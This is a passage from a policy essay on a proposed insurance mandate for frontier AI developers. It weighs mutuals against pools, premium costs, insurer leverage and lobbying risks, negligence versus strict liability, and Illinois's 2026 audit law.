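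A broader mandate would achieve less. If the law required thousands of companies to carry $100 million each in coverage for AI accidents of every kind, insurers would have little reason to study any one company closely. Trout's conversations with people in the industry suggest that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own, and policies would exclude the catastrophic risks.

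Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government could then encourage developers to form a mutual like NEIL, and threaten to make insurance companies form a pool like ANI if the developers did not. A mutual would cost developers less than a pool because it would return any surplus to them.

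At a premium of 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. That is less than 4% of the more than $5 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on research and development in 2024, so a discount for good behaviour would probably not change the company's behaviour much. Trout similarly doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash reserves for accidents.

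The mandate would work mainly through the insurer's power to refuse cover. A developer without cover could not legally operate, however rich it was, so AI insurers would have the leverage that fire insurers had over building owners. Members of a mutual could abuse this power by declaring a competitor's model unsafe because it was selling well, much as steel companies packed a meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code. They might also hesitate to refuse anyone for fear of being refused themselves. A pool run by outside insurers would avoid both problems, but it would know less about the technology.

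### Pricing, lobbying and public rules

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one well enough to charge them different premiums. Trout accepts that this would be difficult, but points out that a government agency would struggle too. An insurer that can't measure a developer's care can still refuse to cover the developer until it adopts certain protections, and can charge more as the developer's business grows, as cyber insurers do.

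That reply works better for dangers that insurers already know about. They estimated the risk of reactor accidents well because they knew what a meltdown was, but the attacks of September 2001 and the long business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic surprised them. Trout suggests requiring the AI insurer to search regularly for new kinds of threat. The nuclear example is also less reassuring for AI because reactors did not gain new abilities every few months.

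Insurers might also use their influence to weaken liability law. They can reduce claims by preventing accidents or by making it harder for victims to sue, and lobbying may be cheaper than safety research. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more when a defendant has insurance, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign that insurers had influenced them. But those reforms concerned thousands of ordinary defendants, and an insurer owned by several of the world's richest companies would have much more political influence.

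Trout raises another problem, which deserves more attention than the lobbying. Under ordinary negligence law, a company is usually liable only if it took less care than is normal in its industry. A single insurer covering the whole industry could therefore limit its claims by keeping that norm low. It would want the worst developer to catch up with the others, but might oppose research showing that they should all do more. Strict liability would remove that incentive, so the mandate works best alongside it. Ohio's bill to protect verified companies would move the law in the opposite direction.

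Effective private rules could also leave governments with no expertise of their own. Trout takes this concern seriously but addresses it only briefly, arguing that private and public rules often support each other. Airbags fit that argument, since insurers spent years pressing for a federal requirement. So does INPO, because its warnings had more effect when a public regulator could act on them.

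In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the law itself requires the audits, a developer rich enough to go without insurance can't avoid them. The state also doesn't have to find an insurer willing to cover the risk, or wait for courts to decide who would be liable for a catastrophe.

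An auditor, however, doesn't pay for the damage if it misses something. If developers choose and pay their auditors, Weil's objection to hired verifiers applies here too. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would have a strong reason to read the audits closely and reject those from lenient firms, so the Illinois law and Trout's mandate could strengthen each other.

Public rules, like private ones, have trouble keeping pace with AI. The start of 2028 comes about 18 months after the signing of the Illinois law. If task length keeps doubling every four months, it will grow more than twentyfold in that time.
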